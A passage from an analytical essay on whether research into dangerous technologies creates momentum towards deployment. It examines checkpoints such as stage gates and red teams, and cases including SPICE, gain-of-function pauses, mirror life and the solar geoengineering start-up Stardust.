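AI Impacts, a research group, has studied cases in which people held back from technologies that seemed very valuable. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from Jeffrey Heninger's work on three of them: geoengineering, nuclear power, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment. Korzekwa estimates that each involved potential gains of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, but warns that the essay is written with more confidence than its author has.

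Social norms had a strong influence, especially when they supported enforceable rules. If Pfizer had defied regulators and infected volunteers with covid, Korzekwa thinks it would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived as a company. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful. Memorable disasters help sustain the norms. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

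Scientists have the most influence early on, when a field is small and politicians have few other people to ask. A few respected scientists may therefore be able to hold a field back, though one of them can also open it up. Geoengineering was close to taboo among climate scientists until 2006, when the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the planet with particles. The number of papers on the subject then rose more than twentyfold in two years.

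Korzekwa's third finding is that blocking deployment slows development. Until about 1970, nuclear plants became cheaper as utilities built more of them. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs directly. They also led engineers to build fewer plants and try fewer designs, so engineers learned less about making plants cheap and safe. This is Arthur's increasing returns in reverse. Nuclear costs may also have risen for other reasons, and a technology that improves mostly in the laboratory would be harder to slow this way.

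Korzekwa raises the most serious doubt, which is that it isn't clear who was tempted to pursue these technologies. Getting covid vaccines a month or two earlier could have been worth a vast amount to society, but the manufacturers might have earned little extra from it. The people who would benefit from cleaner air don't pay the owners of nuclear plants for it. If nobody could have captured much of the value, forgoing these technologies took less restraint.

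Korzekwa also thinks some of the restraint was a mistake, and calls public support for current nuclear safety rules "gravely mistaken". On that view, norms can stop good technologies as well as bad ones. The cases are then evidence that people don't always use what they can build, but not that people are good at choosing what to leave unused. In the earlier example, a strong norm might reduce both *q* and the chance of justified deployment.

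### Which cases people remember

Someone looking for examples of momentum will think of the atomic bomb long before a cancelled Army vehicle. Suppose governments start 100 dangerous programmes, quietly cancel 80, stop ten after a public fight, and deploy ten with terrible results. A historian who knows only the 20 famous ones will conclude that half of all dangerous programmes end in disaster, when the true figure is one in ten.

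Lists of technologies that people refrained from using can leave out those that went unused because nobody much wanted them, which may well be the most common kind. AI Impacts, for example, looked for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue, which makes sense in a study of temptation. But leaving out unwanted technologies can make it seem that stopping a programme always takes a taboo or a campaign, when indifference is often enough. Including them, on the other hand, would credit people with restraint that they never had to exercise.

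Secret programmes are missing from both lists. McNicol and colleagues had to exclude the Pentagon's most secret projects. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological programme until one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Some secret programmes ended without outsiders hearing of them, and others may have continued unnoticed.

Guedj and Scharfstein avoided much of this bias by following every cancer drug in their sample from its first trial, whatever became of it. Historians could try something similar with dangerous technologies by tracing what happened to each item in old research budgets, though they would first have to agree on which items had looked dangerous at the time.

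## Checkpoints between research and use

Kennedy, Nixon and de Klerk each stopped a programme soon after taking office, for their own reasons. People who worry about dangerous technologies don't want to rely on that kind of luck, so both critics and supporters of research have proposed ways to make stopping easier. Each proposal addresses a different route from research to deployment.

| Measure | What it should counter |
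|---|---|
| Stage gates | Drift through small steps, with no decision about the end point |
| Decision-makers who did not start the project | Reluctance to admit a mistake or waste money |
| A separate team that looks for faults | Experts whose careers depend on the technology |
| Limits on patents and private ownership | Lobbying by companies that would profit from deployment |
| Public participation | Decisions that ignore the people at risk |
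| Refusal to begin | All of the above, and accidents during research |

None of these does much about a foreign rival unless the rival adopts it too.

### Stage gates

A stage gate is a checkpoint at which a programme stops unless a named body approves the next stage on stated criteria. Companies used stage gates to manage new products before anyone applied the idea to SAI. Their main advantage is that a programme stops if nobody acts. Between July and November 1962, the draft agreement on Concorde went from feasibility studies to a binding commitment to produce the aircraft. With a stage gate, ministers would have had to convince somebody outside the negotiations before making that commitment.

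A gate has to be quite good to change the balance. In the earlier example, governments deployed a bad technology 20% of the time after research and 5% of the time without it. A gate that stopped half of the bad deployments would cut the 20% to 10%, so research would still double the risk. Two such gates would cut it to 5%, but only if their errors were independent. Two committees that consulted the same experts would tend to miss the same faults. If both gates also blocked a tenth of the good deployments that reached them, the chance of justified deployment would fall from 18% to about 15%.

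The FDA's reviews show that checkpoints can work well when the reviewers have trial results and the power to refuse approval. AI companies that set safety thresholds for releasing their own models have the test results, but they also have a commercial interest in whether the models are released.

### The SPICE balloon

The best-known checkpoint in SAI research was in SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a publicly funded British project. The researchers planned to fly a tethered balloon one kilometre up and spray a little water from a hose. The water was harmless, but a much larger version of the equipment might one day have carried particles to the stratosphere.

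The research council that funded SPICE asked an independent panel to judge the test against five criteria. The team had to show that it had identified the risks and made them acceptable, and that the test complied with regulations. It also had to explain the project's purpose clearly to the public, describe possible future uses and impacts and arrange to keep them under review, and find out what the public and interested groups thought. The panel was satisfied on risk and regulation but wanted more work on the other three, and in September 2011 the council postponed the test. More than 50 campaign groups signed an open letter against the project.

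The SPICE team itself cancelled the flight in May 2012, though its laboratory and modelling work continued. The team said it cancelled because there were no adequate rules for geoengineering research and because one investigator had a patent application for the technology, which created a possible conflict of interest. None of the five criteria covered who would own the technology.

The philosopher Adrian Currie argues in *Geoengineering Tensions* that the cancellation signalled to scientists and funders that geoengineering was a "bad bet". Scientists build careers by publishing steadily in their own discipline, but geoengineering field tests are expensive, uncertain and likely to attract protest, and they require several disciplines. Currie thinks the cancellation may be part of the reason no one ran a field experiment in spraying aerosols over the following six years. (Harvard researchers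 later planned one, SCoPEx, with its own advisory committee.) Currie wants to keep the rules and have funders reward scientists for working under them.

Currie also argues that gates of this kind apply to the wrong people. Scientists don't control either of the dangers he considers, which are that governments will cut emissions less because SAI is available, or will use it without adequate international agreement. He would prefer to tie continued research to funding for emissions cuts and to progress on international agreements.

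This probably underrates gates. A project that stops at a gate leaves less equipment for a government to use and fewer people to lobby for it. A critic of research would count making the field a bad bet as a success. But if cautious academics move to other subjects while a company with investors carries on, the remaining experts will be more enthusiastic as a group, and a public funder's gate won't apply to most of them. Currie, who limits his argument to academic research, also warns that discouragement changes the kinds of people who take part.

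### Patents and public participation

A patent usually lasts about twenty years, and its owner earns nothing from it unless somebody uses or licenses the technology before it expires. The owner therefore has a reason to press for early deployment. A funder can remove this incentive by forbidding patents or by holding them itself. But the weapons laboratories lobbied effectively without needing patents, so a ban on patents would not reduce the influence of jobs and contracts.

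Some owners have used patents to hold a technology back. Leo Szilard assigned his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to the British Admiralty in the 1930s to keep it secret. The Broad Institute, an American research centre, has barred companies that license its gene-editing patents from using them for gene drives, which spread a gene through a wild population. The owner's aims seem to matter more than whether a patent exists. There is hardly any direct evidence on whether limiting patents reduces unjustified deployment.

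Public participation is supposed to include people who would bear the risks but have no role in the programme. When social scientists held discussion groups about SPICE, nearly all the participants were willing to let the balloon test go ahead, but very few were fully comfortable with SAI itself. If people were asked only about the next step at each gate, they could therefore approve a series of steps towards something most of them didn't want.

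McLaren and Corry, in *The politics and governance of research into solar geoengineering*, go further and argue that governing research can help a technology advance. When panels of eminent scientists assess geoengineering, they make it look like a normal subject for policy. Consultations can create interest groups as well as gather the views of existing ones, and organisers may use them to win acceptance for research they already intend to do. Most of these exercises have taken place in rich northern countries. The paper's evidence is mainly an interpretation of other people's studies, and it doesn't show that governments would have been less interested in SAI without the consultations. McLaren and Corry still want oversight, and they recommend an international system that would also cover computer modelling and social science.

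The campaign against the American supersonic airliner suggests that official consultations may not let participants choose the question or take it to a body that can stop the project. William Shurcliff's league acted on its own initiative, not in response to an invitation to comment on a test flight. Its members asked whether the country should have the aircraft at all, and they took that question to Congress, which could cut off the funding.

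### New decision-makers

Staw's early experiments suggested that people put more into a failing project when they had chosen it themselves. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) looked for the same pattern in real decisions at 132 California banks over nine years. A bank that has made a bad loan can set money aside for the expected loss and later write the loan off. Turnover among senior executives predicted both. The losses did not predict turnover, so it doesn't look as if banks were simply firing the executives who had lost money.

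Turnover still might not have caused the write-offs, because a board that had decided to clean up its accounts might have replaced the executives and written off the loans as part of one plan. Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri (2019), in *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks*, avoided this problem by studying government-owned banks in India, where chief executives had to leave at a fixed retirement age. Across 79 such departures, new chief executives raised provisions for bad loans, relative to income, by 8.5% in their first quarter. Lending fell by about 7% during the year of the change.

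Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the new chief executives, who knew little about the loans they had inherited, were protecting themselves against blame, although their extra provisions look like the honesty Staw's theory predicts. The newcomers were not specifically cutting off borrowers whose failure the bank had been hiding by propping them up, and share prices fell by 1.7% around their first results. The extra provisions did anticipate later bad loans, so the caution had some basis. But a newcomer who is cautious about everything will stop good projects along with bad ones. That may be acceptable for a technology that could do irreversible harm.

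Simply expecting a successor can make people more honest. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied a bank in Argentina that usually moved loan officers to new borrowers after three years. Officers managed the bank's relationships with borrowers and rated how likely those borrowers were to repay, so a bad rating reflected on the officer's own work. At the end of the second year, after allowing for other banks' ratings, borrowers with the best rating were as likely to default as those with the second-best. At the end of the third year, when officers expected to move, the gap was 28 percentage points.

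The ratings improved even for borrowers who ended up keeping the same officer, so the prospect of being found out was enough to improve them. An officer who downgraded a borrower in the third year later managed about 15% fewer firms. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the officer's career was two to four times as great. The oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably secure, did not change their ratings.

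A research funder could copy this by announcing at the start that an outsider will take over the programme on a fixed date. The successor would need to be an outsider because, in the experiments in *Vicarious entrapment*, people who felt a connection to the first decision-maker also put more into the failing project. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, found only conditional support for separating the first decision from later ones in a working organisation.

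The Argentine officers also illustrate the case for separating the people who build a technology from those who look for its faults. Congress did this for nuclear power in the 1970s, when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated the industry, and gave regulation to a new agency. David Keith and others have proposed something similar for SAI, with a "blue team" to design a deployment and a "red team" to show how it would fail.

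The members of a red team have to believe the case they are making. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that groups think more productively when a member sincerely disagrees than when somebody plays devil's advocate. The team also needs the right to publish its findings. The outside reviewers of the supersonic airliner lacked that right, and Nixon's administration tried to keep their report confidential.

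### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a pathogen new abilities, and the disputed ones make it more dangerous. In 2011 two laboratories announced that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters said such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. Critics feared that the altered virus would escape. Nobody planned to deploy these viruses, so the case provides little evidence about whether research makes use more likely, but it shows how checkpoints and bans work over time.

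In October 2014, after several accidents at government laboratories, the White House paused funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause affected about twenty projects. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) soon exempted some of them, including attempts to develop mice that could catch MERS, because researchers wanted to test drugs and vaccines on the mice. An advisory board concluded in 2016 that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and a government committee began reviewing the riskiest proposals.

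That committee reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, partly because the agency funding the research decided which ones to refer. It approved the two lines of bird flu research that had started the dispute, which critics saw as a routine approval. A committee's approval rate can't show whether its review works, because scientists who expect it to reject their weakest proposals may never submit them, and a strict committee could then approve everything it sees. Distinguishing a strict committee from a lax one requires checking the projects that never reached it.

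A broader oversight policy, issued in 2024, was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump signed an order that suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and demanded a replacement policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky virology.

The replacement policy, issued on 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026), bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society by, for example, making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, or bringing back an extinct one. A single independent body must review borderline projects, which removes the conflict of interest in letting funders check their own. Scientists still first judge whether their work is borderline, but each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of the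 projects they have cleared. A scientist who fails to report banned work can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy does not yet cover most privately funded research, and agencies have until January 2027 to publish detailed guidance.

The wording worries even some people who wanted tighter rules. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

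The strongest practical complaint about a ban is that it can deprive people of knowledge they will need in a crisis. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that it would prefer to invest in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy allows work on vaccines and treatments, and offers faster review in a declared emergency. But if research takes five years and an epidemic peaks in one, permission to start during the epidemic is of little use. The mice for MERS were useful because researchers could develop them beforehand.

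Banning a line of research does less harm if safer research could supply the same knowledge. Lipsitch has long argued that it often could, for instance through experiments on parts of a virus or on strains that can't spread. Nixon's decision to keep defensive research when he renounced biological weapons is an encouraging precedent, although defensive laboratories can make it harder to convince a rival that offensive work has stopped.

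### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. None exists, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

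In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about the risks of mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, and might not respond to reversed ones. The viruses and microbes that normally kill bacteria might also be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images, or their makers could engineer them to eat ordinary sugars. The scientists therefore thought mirror bacteria might spread widely and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create or fund the creation of such organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would be safe.

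Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the 38, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that John Glass, another of the 38, later said "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. The 2026 American policy bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. No government had passed a law against creating them by September 2026, according to Huxiu, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was appropriate yet.

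Refusing to begin research makes more sense for mirror bacteria than for stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). A government could attempt a crude version of SAI in an emergency without much further research, so refusing to study it leaves a real risk that it would be deployed with little knowledge of its effects. Making a mirror bacterium would take years of deliberate research. Without that research the risk is close to zero, and research can only raise it. A checkpoint between development and deployment would also come too late, because a single escaped living cell could do the harm. Refusal also gives up relatively little, since the main practical hope is for drugs that the body breaks down slowly, and chemists can make mirror molecules for that purpose without making anything alive.

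The 38 scientists did not object to research on mirror molecules, but some of that research would also make a mirror cell easier to build, so it is difficult to decide where to stop. The hardest case is a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins. It could produce long mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also remove one of the largest obstacles to a mirror organism. Banning only the finished organism would let scientists complete nearly every step towards it, after which a much less skilled group might manage the last one. If the ban also covered the ribosome, the margin of safety would be wider, but some useful drug research would be lost to prevent a danger that nobody can safely test.

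## Solar geoengineering: the most closely examined case

Scientists have studied stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) for long enough to check the slippery-slope argument Jamieson made in 1996 against what has happened since. If research creates institutional momentum, budgets should grow, people with a financial interest should start to lobby, tests should get larger, and unfavourable findings should make little difference. The first three might also happen with a good technology, so research that continued regardless of unfavourable findings would be the clearest sign of a path towards unjustified deployment.

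Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found "low agreement" on the slippery slope, which meant that specialists disagreed about it, not that they thought it unlikely. The panel grades agreement separately from probability. Ten experts would agree closely whether they all put the chance at 2% or all put it at 90%.

### A workshop in London

Bellamy and Healey reached a more definite conclusion in *‘Slippery slope’ or ‘uphill struggle’?* (2018). They invited 16 people from government, industry, campaign groups and universities, most of them British, to a one-day workshop. Four groups each took two of four proposals for altering the climate and sketched how research might develop over the next twenty years. The groups foresaw so many obstacles that Bellamy and Healey called the prospect an "uphill struggle" and advised governments to consider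 encouraging research responsibly as well as restraining it.

Only two of the groups, eight people in all, discussed SAI. One group thought SAI was too dangerous to use and doubted that anyone ever would, though they expected research to continue. The other argued that more research would add to the uncertainty. Both expected research to speed up if climate change did more harm. Some of the obstacles behind the phrase "uphill struggle", such as the high cost of capturing carbon dioxide from the air, had nothing to do with SAI.

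This is weak evidence, because the expectations of eight people at a one-day workshop can't establish how governments and companies will behave. The participants suggested only government funding as a way to support SAI research, but by the end of 2025 a private company had raised more than any single government had provided. A field that struggles to win its first grants may still be hard to stop once it has laboratories and permanent staff. Bellamy and Healey themselves say nobody should dismiss the slippery slope, and recommend keeping the technologies flexible as they develop.

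### Iron in the ocean and a pause in Britain

Daniel Bodansky, a legal scholar, and Andy Parker, who runs a charity that funds research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in developing countries, looked at real programmes. Their 2021 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, "Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard", describes ocean iron fertilisation, which adds iron to the sea so that algae grow, absorb carbon dioxide and carry some of it to the depths when they die. Critics warned that even harmless experiments would be the first step on a slippery slope. But more than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on how well the method worked and raised concerns about side effects, and funders turned to other ways of removing carbon.

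With iron fertilisation, people seem to have responded to bad findings in the way that critics of research doubt they will, but the experiments were not the only obstacle. DW's *Why scientists warn of privately funded geoengineering* (2026) reports that several American start-ups had planned to sell carbon credits from fertilisation before 2013, when governments agreed on rules that allow research but not commercial use. According to Skibba's *How One Company Wants to Make Geoengineering Profitable*, the businessman Russ George dumped 100 tons of iron sulphate into the Pacific off British Columbia in July 2012 without waiting for permission. It is hard to tell whether the findings or the rules did more to stop the start-ups.

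Iron fertilisation disappointed people mainly because it didn't seem to work well. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) would almost certainly cool the planet, so bad findings about it are more likely to concern side effects, which a government facing lethal heat might be more willing to accept.

Bodansky and Parker's other example is Britain, where the Royal Society recommended in 2009 that the country spend £100 million on research into altering the climate. The government funded three solar geoengineering projects, but these ended in 2014 and had not been replaced when Bodansky and Parker wrote. Britain also cut its emissions by more than 30% after the Royal Society's report, though they concede that nobody knows how much it would have cut them if geoengineering had never come up.

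Britain has since become the leading government funder. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is running a £56.8 million programme on "climate cooling", and SRM360's *What's New in Solar Geoengineering Funding?* calculates that Britain accounts for 94% of the government money committed worldwide from 2026 onwards. So Bodansky and Parker can no longer use Britain as an example of a country that looked into solar geoengineering and lost interest. But it isn't a good example of momentum either, because momentum should have kept the earlier projects going. They closed, and a new agency set up the current programme about a decade later.

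### Budgets

SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) puts worldwide funding at $19.1 million between 2011 and 2015 and $214 million between 2021 and 2025, more than an eightfold increase after inflation. Funders have already committed another $154 million from 2026 onwards. SRM360 is a non-profit information service whose board includes senior staff from two of the organisations it tracks.

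About a third of the money in 2021–25 went to one company, the SAI developer Stardust. Excluding Stardust, funding was still about seven times as high as a decade earlier. *Geoengineering the stratosphere*, published by the campaign group behind Geoengineering Monitor, also reports that funding nearly tripled in 2025, but attributes most of the increase to public money. The two organisations may be counting multi-year grants differently.

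Solar geoengineering is still a small field, with funding that has averaged about $44 million a year, while investment in clean energy exceeded $2 trillion in 2025. Funders had spent a total of $267 million on it by the end of 2025, less than a fifth of what Stardust once told investors it might earn in a single year of full deployment. Past spending has therefore covered only a small part of what deployment would cost, and it gives governments little financial reason to proceed. The people whose careers now depend on the field could create more pressure to deploy than the money already spent.

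### Stardust

Three Israeli physicists, Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman, founded Stardust in 2023. According to Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*, Yedvab and Spector became convinced that the world was failing to deal with climate change, then read two documents that drew them to SAI: a 2021 report in which the US National Academies recommended a federal research programme, and a 1997 newspaper article by the physicist Edward Teller. A call for research thus helped to inspire an attempt to build the technology, although the academies had proposed a government programme, not a private company.

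Stardust, which has raised $75 million, says it is doing research and development, not deployment (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). That is accurate, but much of the work is development rather than research. The company has designed a particle and the machinery to disperse it, is seeking patents, and hopes to have a factory and a fleet of aircraft ready by about 2030. Yedvab says that only governments will decide whether to use the technology.

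Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, describes a 2023 Stardust presentation to investors that projected full deployment as soon as 2035, with revenue of around $1.5 billion a year. Stardust says the presentation no longer reflects its thinking, but its investors can expect little return unless somebody eventually pays to use the technology. In *How one controversial startup hopes to cool the planet*, Temple quotes the economist Gernot Wagner, who warned that financial pressure could "drive the timelines".

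Stardust has also begun to lobby, hiring the law firm Holland & Knight in early 2025. *Geoengineering startup has been secretly lobbying Congress for months* (Hiar and Mathiesen, 2025) reported that the firm did not disclose the work as the law requires, and that it blamed a clerical error. Yedvab said that Stardust was telling members of Congress about its work and the need for oversight, and was not asking for money. He may want oversight, but rules would also give the company a legal route to its first sale. Stardust is the kind of interest group that Jamieson predicted, though there is no sign yet that it has moved any government closer to deployment.

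Stardust has also tried to change the question. In an April 2026 email, which Geoengineering News (2026) reproduced in *Update from Stardust*, the company wrote that people had been discussing whether to research the technology at all and should now ask what a safe version would look like. Engineers have to ask that, but the question leaves out the possibility that no version is acceptable. In December, Spector and three co-authors argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) that engineered particles could help build the measurement tools needed for any decision. If governments accept this, they will have a use for such particles before they have decided whether to cool the planet.

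It is harder to say how Stardust would respond to bad findings. Legal Planet's *Should private firms be involved in cooling the planet* (2025) compares Stardust to a drug company, which has so much to gain from favourable results that governments regulate its trials tightly. Until May 2026, scientists had to sign non-disclosure agreements to study Stardust's technology. The company then published the composition of its particles, which are made of silica, and six papers that outsiders can now criticise.

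Sulphate particles, which most SAI research concerns, may damage the ozone layer and add to air pollution. Yedvab doesn't consider them a safe or responsible option, so Stardust designed a different particle. David Keith, who has long argued for SAI research, replies that no particle is inert in the stratosphere and that sulphates, which scientists have studied for decades, are almost certainly the better choice. Both men continue to work on SAI despite their doubts about each other's material. Replacing a faulty material is sensible, but the replacements would look like momentum if no fault in any material ever counted against SAI itself.

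### Outdoor tests

Tests have not become steadily larger. DW reported that only two experiments releasing small amounts of aerosol had been completed since 2008, one in Russia and one in Britain. Public opposition has stopped better-known experiments, and the SPICE team cancelled its balloon flight in 2012.

Harvard's SCoPEx would have released a tiny quantity of particles from a balloon to see how they behaved in the stratosphere. The first flight, planned for Sweden in 2021, was meant only to test the equipment. The researchers postponed it after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and in 2024 Harvard announced that the experiment would not go ahead.

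SCoPEx shows that opponents can stop a prestigious project at an early step. But its cancellation doesn't show that researchers respond to bad findings, because the experiment ended before it could produce any. Keith, who had run Harvard's solar geoengineering programme, stayed in the field and now leads a larger initiative at the University of Chicago, with ten permanent faculty positions planned.

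Stardust's announced tests do not seem to have taken place. In October 2025, Yedvab said "outdoor contained experiments" could begin as soon as April 2026, according to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*. Stardust planned to draw stratospheric air into a modified jet and test the particles on board. By February Yedvab had said there would be no outdoor tests for now, and in June the company was still testing its materials in the laboratory, as WAMC's *A solar geoengineering company* (2026) reported.

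There is some doubt about whether earlier tests were solar geoengineering experiments. SRM360's *Stardust* notes that the 2023 presentation mentioned outdoor experiments with "test particles" at low altitude. The company says these were equipment checks with ordinary materials, such as the white smoke used at air shows, and doesn't count them as such experiments.

ARIA is funding a balloon flight that will expose mineral dust to the stratosphere inside a box and bring the dust back. SRM360's *Natural Materials for Stratospheric Aerosol Injection* lists the flight for 2026–28. The flight would release nothing, so it is a smaller step than the experiment Harvard abandoned.

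Refusing to do research doesn't prevent people from trying a crude version of SAI. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, did hardly any research before it began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide in 2022, and it has launched more of them than anyone else. It sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. By early 2026 it had launched 213, too few to have a measurable effect on the climate. Mexico responded with a ban, and by December the company had 13 months of cash left, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

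### From ten tonnes to a cooler planet

Much larger tests have now been proposed. In September 2026 Reflective, a non-profit that wants to speed up SAI research, published a plan with 45 research activities. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) estimates that reaching an informed decision about whether to begin cooling the planet would take at least ten years and $370 million, which is more than everyone had spent on the field by the end of 2025.

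| Phase | Work | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory studies and engineering | None |
| 1 | Measuring how particles form and grow | About 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in total |
| 2 | Measuring how winds carry particles around the world | Larger and sustained |
| 3 | "Monitored cooling" | A slow increase that people could pause or reverse |

Ten tonnes is about a millionth of the amount needed to cool the planet by 1°C for a year. Current models disagree by a factor of about two on how much cooling a given injection would produce. Gruener expects the first outdoor phase to reduce that uncertainty by roughly a quarter, and the second to bring the total reduction to about two thirds.

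A critic could say this table depicts the slippery slope, since each phase prepares for the next and the last one is deployment. Reflective responds with a checkpoint before each of the last two phases. The evidence would have to show that projections had improved, that SAI could reduce climate risks in at least one scenario, and that the next phase would be both useful and responsible. Gruener writes that if the research shows that SAI is a bad idea, the plan "will have done its job".

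These checkpoints are weaker than they appear. If the evidence falls short, "the work is repeated or the program stops", so a programme could fail the same test several times and still continue. Reflective also leaves independent people to agree on the final criteria and how to judge them. That is better than judging its own work, but no group has that job yet.

Governments may find it hard to create one. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes three crisis simulations in which 35 academics, campaigners and policy specialists played governments and other parties. None of the simulations produced an agreement on how to govern SAI. The players used the unclear border between research and deployment to protect their own countries' experiments, and often overlooked the scientists in the room. Two days of role-play is not much better evidence than Bellamy and Healey's workshop, but real governments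 could use the unclear border in the same way.

### Opponents

Opposition has grown along with the budgets. The 2022 letter that Clark criticised has become a campaign for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, under which governments would not fund the technology's development, grant patents on it, allow outdoor experiments or deploy it. More than 600 academics and 2,000 civil society organisations support the campaign, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Research reveals increase in solar geoengineering funding in last five years*. African environment ministers have also repeatedly rejected solar geoengineering. No non-use agreement exists yet, and the UN Environment Assembly has adopted neither of the two resolutions on solar geoengineering that countries have proposed, as Lazard (2026) notes in *Planetary Power*.

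Some American states have gone further than the UN. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances intended to alter the weather or sunlight, and Florida and Louisiana passed similar bans in 2025. Part of the support for these laws came from people who believe that aircraft are already spraying chemicals on the public. A state ban can stop a local experiment, but another country could still inject particles that spread around the world.

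These forces make a smooth slide into deployment less likely, but they don't necessarily make decisions more sensitive to evidence. A law that someone supports because they believe in a spraying programme that doesn't exist would block careful and reckless experiments alike, and new findings about SAI would give that person no reason to change their mind.

### Lock-in and people not yet born

McKinnon's *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* describes four ways a programme could become hard to stop. Once it has started, alternatives become harder to fund. Knowledge about it also grows faster than knowledge about the alternatives. People get used to it, and children born during a long test might never know an unaltered sky. Finally, each country's programme gives other countries a reason to speed up their own. McKinnon thinks the last stage of testing would have to be global deployment, so a programme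 that nobody stops will end in deployment.

The first two of these feedbacks would mainly help one version of SAI beat another, as happens between competing technologies in Arthur's model. Habit and rivalry are better reasons to expect SAI itself to be deployed.

McKinnon is mainly concerned about people in the distant future, who would suffer most if a war or another disaster abruptly ended a long deployment. She borrows a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which people should take precautions, even without knowing the exact probability, when the possible losses are massive, they understand how the losses would come about, and the conditions for them are accumulating. Research that met this test would itself call for precautions, so nobody could justify it as a precaution against climate change.

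McKinnon then imagines that governments research SAI carelessly but everything turns out well. They deploy it in 2060, start phasing it out in 2160, and hand on a stable climate by 2300. She argues that people in 2300 would still have a serious complaint against us because we had exposed them to a danger we could have reduced, just as we blame drunk drivers who get home without hitting anyone.

A drunk driver, however, has a safe alternative, such as taking a taxi. If emissions cuts come too slowly, as McKinnon assumes they will, every option leaves future people at some risk, and they might equally complain that we had left them to try SAI without researching it first. McKinnon's answer is to check research continuously for signs of lock-in, with the power to restrict or close a programme, even one that only does modelling. She isn't asking for a moratorium. Research with these safeguards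 is a better precaution than research without them, whether or not it is better than no research. She also warns that a well-tested technology could be more dangerous than an untested one in the hands of a ruthless government, because it would be more likely to work. Gardiner and McKinnon (2024) extended her concern to the danger that people will shape SAI around their own generation's interests, from the research stage onwards.

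Whether the conditions for lock-in are really accumulating is, McKinnon writes, "an entirely empirical question".

### Warming as a common cause

In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberately intervening in the climate, a subject most scientists once avoided discussing. The summit looks like the normalisation that Tang describes, but Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes its timing to the failure to limit warming to 1.5°C. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the summit, said that existing climate policy could no longer lead to a safe future. Stardust's founders explain their own work in a similar way.

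Worsening warming could therefore be driving both the research and the interest in using SAI, without the research having much effect on that interest. Restricting research might prevent an unjustified deployment if research makes governments more willing to deploy SAI. But if warming is what makes them more willing, restricting research would leave them just as willing and less well informed, and the chance of them deploying SAI without understanding its effects would rise as warming worsens.

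The timing of past research doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Interest in geoengineering research grew after Crutzen's 2006 article, although the climate had not suddenly changed. Britain let its projects lapse in 2014, just before a run of record temperatures. The US government has committed less than $400,000 to research from 2026 onwards, even though the country is still warming. So warming can't be the only influence on research, but the timing doesn't show whether research makes anyone more eager to use SAI.

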